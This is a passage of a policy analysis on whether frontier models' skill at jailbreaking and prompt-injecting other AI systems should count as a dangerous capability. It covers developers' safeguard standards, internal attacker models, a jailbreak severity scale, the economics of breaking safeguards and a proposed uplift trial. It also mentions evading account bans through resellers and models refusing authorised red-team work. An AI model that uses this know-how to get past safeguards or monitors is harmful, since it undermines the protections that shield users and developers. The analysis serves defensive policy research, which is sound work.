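Jailbreaking matters much more in the parts of these documents that set out how strong safeguards must be. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and fairly small teams would find safeguards difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends safeguards that also hold against well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard for known weapons but won't guarantee it, because attackers continually adapt.

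These standards describe attackers by their staff and money and leave out the AI systems they might use. If an AI model let one attacker do the work of a specialist team, the difference between the two standards would begin to shrink. A safeguard that met the lower standard could then fail it months later, even if the safeguard hadn't changed.

Anthropic's policy also commits it to keeping classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 4.4% in their original test. The policy doesn't specify whether new classifiers must match that result or only match how the initial ones would perform against current attacks. The second standard is presumably lower, because the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack has since worked on Constitutional Classifiers. A new classifier could meet it and still do much worse than the initial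 ones did in the original test.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for model weights. It reasoned in part that the relevant weapons risk involved large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

The policy mentions skill at finding jailbreaks as something to measure only once, as a goal for Anthropic's own defenders. In its plan for the automated-research threshold, the company wants its internal red-teaming to find potential jailbreaks better than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic doesn't specify whether people or models would do this work, but a trained attacker model is an obvious candidate given GPT-Red's results on prompt injection.

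#### When a stronger attacker appears

A new attacker model can make an unchanged system less safe, and rules about when to reassess a model don't always allow for that. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI updates its safety report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are changes in the model's capabilities, changes in how people use or integrate it, and serious incidents. They don't include another company's release of a much stronger attacker model, which could also undermine that basis.

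OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, this lets an old report stand even if attackers have improved a great deal since, unless something has triggered the broader rule. By contrast, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

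Other parts of OpenAI's framework come closer to covering this risk. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques for drawing out its abilities improve. It may also ask outside experts to stress-test the safeguards of models that are approaching a new tier. The EU code requires safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure and gives jailbreaking as an example. A developer could satisfy all of these provisions with human testers, attacker models or both.

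OpenAI plans for attacks by its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". During training and testing that involves tools, the company's internal monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. These rules apply only inside the company, so they don't cover a customer who uses an OpenAI model to attack a competitor's model.

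### Restricted uses and trusted access

A company can restrict a use of its models without setting a threshold for it. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's set of rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Attacks on AI safeguards don't fit clearly into any one of its categories.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups according to how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and red-teaming, until it can better limit them to trusted users. It allows many low-risk dual uses but blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. Its classifiers aren't meant to block benign uses.

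The prohibited group includes evading antivirus software and disguising malicious code. This closely resembles getting a message past a safeguard classifier, since in both cases the attacker disguises something to get it through an automatic screen, but the list refers to conventional security tools. These classifiers don't cover social engineering without malware, which looks more like persuading a chatbot, or getting past the systems that keep bots off websites. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these excluded subjects and doesn't consider others harmful. A request to Fable 5 for help with a jailbreak could therefore be treated differently depending on whether it looks like red-teaming, evasion or persuasion.

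Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and treats finding the rest as low-risk. If it judged the design of attacks on AI systems the same way, much of the work in *Claudini* would probably count as low-risk, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did it about as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

Trusted-access programmes relax safeguards for people the company has vetted. In its plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) gives safety testing as a reason to adjust a model's safeguards for a partner, and proposes to judge partners on their trustworthiness and whether their intended use is beneficial. The current Responsible Scaling Policy keeps classifier exemptions for trusted users. Claude refused to write attack messages for Sheoran and Hao's authorised test, a problem that trusted access could in principle solve. A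 classifier exemption alone wouldn't be enough, because the model itself refused.

Access can also come with narrow terms. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work. Those terms would plausibly cover testing whether an AI coding agent follows malicious instructions in a file, but probably not testing whether a chatbot provides dangerous chemistry information.

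GPT-Red is the clearest case of a company restricting a model because it can break safeguards. OpenAI keeps it internal so that attackers can't get the "malicious capabilities" that OpenAI deliberately trained into it. No published threshold required this. The *Frontier Governance Framework* may not apply to GPT-Red, since it covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal models only when the risk comes from the model circumventing oversight. GPT-Red attacks other models because OpenAI tells it to, which is not circumventing oversight.

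### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Frameworks rate models, but after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government also needed a way to rate individual jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to its Mythos models for defence. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

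The level depends on scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or for help that significantly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
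- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person reported and kept secret, gets zero.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can then raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

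If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated only informational, even if it is public, easy to use and works on everything. Anthropic illustrates this with three hypothetical cases involving the software flaw Log4Shell. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. Both are rated more severe than the third, in which a present-day model finds the flaw and the rating falls to CJS-0 because capability gain is zero. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but the third is rated lower because other tools can now find the flaw too.

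Some of the thresholds for weapons use a fixed baseline instead. For novices making known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a model from looking harmless merely because its competitors have become equally dangerous.

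The choice of baseline would greatly affect any measure of help with attacks on AI safeguards. In the earlier example based on the capability-gap curve, the frontier attacker added 8 percentage points over an up-to-date open-weight model. It would add 28 points over a fixed baseline set by an old model. The 8-point figure is more useful for deciding whether to restrict one company's model, while the 28-point figure better describes how much harder defenders' work has become.

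#### How an attacker model would change a score

The scale rates the jailbreak regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. Using an attacker model could still change the rating, and the effect would differ between the axes.

An attacker model would probably change ease of weaponization most. Anthropic counts expertise in using language models under this factor and expertise in hacking under capability gain. An attacker model mainly supplies the first kind. If it can adapt a known technique to a new request and retry after refusals, the user needs much less skill with the target model.

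Discoverability would also rise, because a jailbreak that takes a specialist months to find would be easier to obtain if finding it no longer required a specialist. Secrecy would give less protection, since a second attacker with a good automated search might rediscover a technique that the first finder had reported in confidence. This depends on the search succeeding against strong defences, and there is little public evidence that a general-purpose attacker model can do that against the best-defended models.

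Capability gain should mostly stay the same, because it measures how useful the target's answers are. A model that can explain only familiar vulnerabilities is no more useful after a clever jailbreak than after a clumsy one. Jailbreaks that damage the target's reasoning are a partial exception, since a better attacker might find one that does less damage. Anthropic also lowers the score when an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones. A capable second model might do that sorting, but part of the gain would then come from that model rather than the jailbreak.

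The breadth score depends on whether the technique being rated is a single jailbreak or the program that writes them. Franco's attacker wrote a new jailbreak for each request. Such jailbreaks could each score close to zero, even if the program that wrote them worked on hundreds of different tasks. Rating the program would give a high score and a more realistic picture of the threat. The draft was evidently written for reusable jailbreaks, and it doesn't settle which of the two to rate.

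Because Anthropic adds the scores, an attacker model could raise a jailbreak's severity level by increasing only its ease and discoverability scores, unless capability gain is zero. Reviewers might also raise the rating because patching one jailbreak achieves little if the attacker's software can write another within hours. They could reasonably treat that as a problem with no foreseeable fix.

The scale could also apply to a jailbreak that lets an attacker use a frontier model against other AI systems. But the scale covers only cybersecurity, and the draft doesn't specify whether defeating another model's safeguards is an offensive cyber task. If it is, the rating would depend on what else the attacker could have used. For example, once Kimi K2.6 was available, a jailbreak that only unlocked Claude Opus 4.6 for the research in *Claudini* would have had a capability gain of about zero and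 would have been rated CJS-0.

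## Arguments for and against treating it as a dangerous capability

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger is significant if the capability lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. Musheno applies the definition to hacking, biology, and nuclear and military systems, but it also fits attacks on AI safeguards, because a safeguard is a constraint. The dispute is therefore about how much a frontier model weakens safeguards, and for which attackers.

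### The case for a new category

The argument has to be reconstructed from several authors. Its first premise is that stronger models are better attackers, which Panfilov and colleagues showed for 22 open-weight models. This is the best-supported premise, although none of those attackers was close to a 2026 frontier model.

The argument also depends on safeguards being an important barrier. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as the main barrier between a model's most dangerous knowledge and people who want to misuse it. At least one armed group seems to have tried to get past them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave cites Cambridge research on Boko Haram, which has used language models to develop explosives and has trained its cells in jailbreaking. But safeguards are rarely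 the only barrier. A model can't supply a laboratory or enriched uranium, as the CSIS paper points out, so this premise is strongest for cyberattacks, which happen entirely on computers.

The last premise is that each stronger release can weaken protections on systems already in use. The capability-gap curve gives a rough estimate of this effect. In their revised paper, Panfilov and colleagues report median coefficients of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If a deployed model and its best attacker both score 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, the predicted success rate is 31%. If another company then releases an attacker that scores 0.88, the gap becomes 0.61 and the predicted rate rises to 56%, although the deployed model hasn't changed. The curve describes models without classifiers or account bans, so the rise for a protected service could be much smaller.

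Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to make their models harder to jailbreak and to prevent them from being used to jailbreak other models. Panfilov and colleagues propose that developers benchmark a model's attacking ability before releasing it, but they don't specify a score that should delay a release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies and finds that they set thresholds where a capability would pose severe risk, so a benchmark alone would not be enough to set one for this capability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that jailbroken models have so far done little or no real-world harm. They expect the risk to grow as AI systems gain more ability to act, and cite a robot dog that researchers jailbroke into causing physical harm.

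Another argument for a threshold, reconstructed here rather than taken from a published position, is based on who bears the harm. A developer whose model helps someone make a weapon can strengthen that model's safeguards, but when the model helps someone jailbreak a competitor's product, much of the harm falls on the competitor and its customers, who had no say in the release. A threshold shared across the industry would give the developer a commercial reason to measure this problem, which it otherwise has little reason to do.

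### Whether attackers need a frontier model

Cheap tools and open-weight models may already be good enough to break safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that low-skill attackers nearly always got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards. In *Claudini*, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did attack research about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has tried to break each leading open-weight model as it came out and has always succeeded within hours.

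The counterargument is that the best-defended closed models are much harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's cheap search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the interview, a determined expert needs weeks to jailbreak OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Using a frontier model as the attacker could save much of that time. But using an open-weight model might too, so this shows only that uplift is possible.

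A related objection is that attackers can avoid the systems that are hard to break, as Timm and colleagues point out. Gleave expects that if all US developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

The objection that attackers can just use a model with weaker safeguards is strong for jailbreaks but fails for prompt injection, because the victim has already chosen the model. It also requires the less protected model to be capable enough for the attacker's purpose. Closed models with weak safeguards may also improve, since FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with existing defences. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

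### What a cheaper break changes

How much a frontier model helps attackers depends on what they could do without it. Suppose that breaking a well-defended system takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. With the model's help, it takes 5 hours of the expert's time and $500 of computing, for a total cost of $1,000.

The model cuts the cost of a break from $4,000 to $1,000, so attackers willing to pay an amount in that range can now afford one. The work still requires an expert, so a novice benefits only by hiring one for five hours. An expert with little free time could now do it over a couple of evenings. A full-time attacker could complete eight breaks a week instead of one, and those eight would cost $8,000 instead of $32,000.

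Suppose an equally capable system costs *A* dollars to break without the model's help. A sensible attacker chooses the cheaper target, so they pay the smaller of $4,000 and *A* without the model, and the smaller of $1,000 and *A* with it.

| Cost of breaking the alternative | Attacker pays without the model | Attacker pays with the model | Budgets newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative exists | $4,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 to $4,000 |
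| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| $300 | $300 | $300 | None |

If another system costs less than $1,000 to break, an attacker choosing on price would not attack the well-defended one, even with the model's help. FAR.AI estimated that breaking Grok 4.5 cost well below that in every domain where it found a universal jailbreak. The $3,000 saving therefore doesn't benefit an attacker who finds Grok's answers just as useful. It would matter again if Grok's developer fixed the weaknesses and no other cheap target remained.

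The other models available to the attacker matter in the same way. If an attacker could do the job using an unlocked open-weight model, with 8 hours of expert time and $400 of computing, the total cost would be $1,200. The frontier model would then save only $200 and make the attack newly affordable only to people with budgets between $1,000 and $1,200.

The example also assumes that both routes always work. Suppose instead that the expert alone always succeeds, but each attempt with the model succeeds with probability *q* and the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. A success with the model then costs $1,000/*q* on average, so the model saves money only if *q* is above 25%.

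Fast patching raises the price for every attacker, but it also makes an attacker model more valuable to those determined to keep their access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. An attacker who needs ten breaks over a year because the developer keeps patching would pay $40,000 without the model and $10,000 with it.

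### Whether the harm is large enough

Breaking a safeguard achieves little if the target can't do anything dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak with no capability gain. A critic could conclude that developers should measure hacking and weapons knowledge in the target model and not worry about which model attacked it.

However, the well-defended models are also among the most capable. In some cases, jailbreaks used to make a model's answers much worse. Gleave mentions an ETH Zurich study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, but Zhu and colleagues found that their strongest model lost little. Gleave advises developers not to rely on this loss for safety. The objection is still valid for testing, because a model's attack ability has no fixed level of danger. Any threshold would have to specify which systems the model can break and what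 an attacker could then do with them.

Defenders can also use models that are good at attacking to make systems safer, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Gleave spent a decade working on such attacks and long expected attackers to keep the advantage. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed harmful help over several turns. A change too small to see can fool an image classifier, but a jailbreaker has to keep a model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He is less optimistic about requests that could serve either attack or defence, where the right answer depends on who is asking.

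Defenders don't all benefit at the same time, though. Gleave estimates that new safeguards need about a year of work before they are ready for production. A company that starts late could spend that year facing attackers with better models.

The defensive argument is strongest against making models refuse all such work. Gleave says that investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help with the analysis. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their test requests for the same reason. But testing a model's attacking ability before release would not by itself restrict defenders.

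### Whether a threshold could work

One argument against treating the ability as a dangerous capability is that existing thresholds might already cover it. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking or AI research will probably also be good at attacking AI systems, so its developer would already have to protect it. This objection is a reconstruction, and it is plausible for attack research and for hijacking coding agents.

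The argument that existing categories already cover this capability is weaker for jailbreaks that depend on persuasion, which most cyber tests don't measure. The threshold for automated research is too high to catch a model that can improve attack software but can't replace a research department. A model that crosses the cyber threshold may also get the wrong protections. The CSIS paper recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening, and a malware classifier isn't designed to detect jailbreaks. Developers could close many of these gaps without creating a new category by adding attacks on AI safeguards to their cyber tests.

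Defences keep changing, which is another practical difficulty. According to OpenAI, one class of prompt injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker that relied on it would cross a 50% threshold against the older model but fall far short against the newer one. Companies also patch at different speeds. Gleave says that one developer treats a serious universal jailbreak as its top priority, while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

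FAR.AI faced a similar problem with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It published the list as Version 1.0 and plans to revise it as attacks and defences change. A threshold could also use a dated set of targets and compare each new model with the best open-weight attacker on that set. This would require regular retesting, but it would let restrictions on a closed model expire once an open-weight model attacks equally well, since they would no longer protect anybody.

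### Four policy options

The options differ in who has to act and in what they need to know first.

| Option | Closest named position | What it requires | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate threshold | Reconstruction, extending the pre-release test that Panfilov and colleagues propose | Stronger protections for a model that attacks AI systems too well | Uplift over the best open-weight attacker, against current defences |
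| A standing assumption that attackers have the best available model | *Claudini*, for research on defences | Safeguards that hold against that model | The cost of breaking each system, retested as attackers improve |
| Restricted access to specialist attackers | OpenAI's treatment of GPT-Red | Keeping trained attackers internal or limiting them to vetted testers | How much the training adds to the ordinary model |
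| No special treatment | Reconstruction, close to current frameworks | Nothing beyond existing thresholds | Checks that existing tests would catch a serious increase |

The case for a separate threshold depends most on whether frontier models give attackers uplift, which is unresolved. If frontier models are much better attackers than open-weight models, restricting them could protect other companies' systems until those catch up, which would probably take months. If they aren't, restricting them would achieve almost nothing and would inconvenience testers.

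People would also get around restrictions on a general-purpose model. Anthropic has blocked accounts based in China, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers make the block easy to avoid. Instead of identity checks, he suggests a minimum deposit, which would make banned accounts more expensive to replace.

The standing assumption avoids the question of uplift. It leaves the work to the company that runs the safeguard, which can fix it, and it applies whether the attacker rents a frontier model or downloads an open one. *Claudini* argues that attacks designed by AI agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that a defence that fails cannot credibly be called robust. That argument concerns research on defences, using attacks that need access to the target's weights, so applying it to commercial services goes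 beyond what the paper argues.

It would also need a limit on the attacker's resources, because almost any system will break if an attacker can try long enough. For example, a developer might have to show that someone with the best publicly available model and $10,000 would probably fail. Small companies might be unable to run such a test themselves and would then need an outside tester or results from the company that supplies their model.

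Restricting specialist attackers is a narrower step that would affect few people, since few outside the developer need a model like GPT-Red. There is fairly good evidence that it attacks better than the model it came from. A developer can measure what the training added by giving both models the same targets and number of queries, as Wallace and colleagues did. The policy wouldn't stop someone from training an open-weight attacker. It would also leave outside testers with weaker tools unless the developer gave some of them access.

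Developers would be right to give this capability no special treatment if frontier models add nothing important to what attackers already have. The shortage of reported cases can't show that, because most such attacks would probably stay hidden. Developers who choose this option would still need to test periodically how well their models can attack other systems' safeguards, or they would have no way of knowing when to reconsider.

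A company could combine these policies by testing its safeguards against the best public attacker and keeping its own specialist attacker private. It doesn't need to wait for proof of uplift to do either. It should wait for that proof before adopting a separate threshold, because the threshold would burden ordinary users of the model.

### A trial that could settle the question of uplift

The CSIS paper recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. A trial for attacks on AI safeguards could apply this to individual novices and experts. The design that follows is a reconstruction. Researchers would randomly assign the members of each skill level to one of four groups:

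- People with a search engine and public attack software.
- People with those tools and the best open-weight model, unlocked.
- People with those tools and a frontier model as customers get it, including its refusals.
- People with those tools and the same frontier model without refusals, which only its developer could supply.

The second group is the essential baseline. OpenAI's comparison of human contestants, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red is a useful template, but it didn't include an open-weight attacker or people working with a model. All three groups with a model should get the same budget and written guidance, because much of the attackers' success in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues came from the guidance. Their test of putting each request to the target directly is also worth keeping, because it identifies requests that the target will fulfill without an attack.

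The targets should be current commercial services, and at least one should be among the best defended. Researchers should attack them with the developers' permission, while classifiers, monitoring and account bans are switched on. They can use harmless but forbidden requests in place of dangerous ones, so a successful attack releases nothing harmful. All groups should work during the same weeks, so a patch affects everyone equally.

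The main result would be the time and money each person spends before the first working break, including the cost of replacing banned accounts. Participants should then use the broken system to finish a harmless stand-in task, because people who get an answer may not be able to use it. The CSIS paper gives an example from biology, contrasting the study in which AI helped non-experts write feasible virus-recovery protocols with a laboratory trial of 153 people, which found no significant effect on completing the work.

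Many participants will never succeed, so the analysis should compare how often people succeed per hour of work. If one group's rate is *h* times another's, the number of successes needed across two equal groups is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cutting the average time from 40 hours to 5, as in the cost example, makes *h* equal to 8, and about eight successes would be enough, though the formula is only rough for such small numbers. For *h* = 2, the trial needs about 66 successes, and for *h* = 1.25 about 630. If a quarter of participants succeed, 630 successes would take about 2,500 people. Gray Swan has attracted more than 4,500 people to a single contest, so a trial of this size is possible, but well-defended targets would produce fewer successes and require more people.

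Comparing the groups would help in choosing a policy. If people with the ordinary frontier model break well-defended systems with far less effort than people with the open-weight one, there is a strong case for a separate threshold, especially if novices gain the most. If the two groups do equally well and both beat the group without a model, AI does help attackers, but restricting frontier models wouldn't remove that help, and defenders should assume that attackers have it. If only the frontier model without refusals does better than the open-weight model, the refusals are preventing the uplift, and the developer should test how easily an attacker can get around them. If none of the models helps, and the trial was large enough to detect a useful reduction in effort, there would be little reason for special treatment until a much stronger model comes out.
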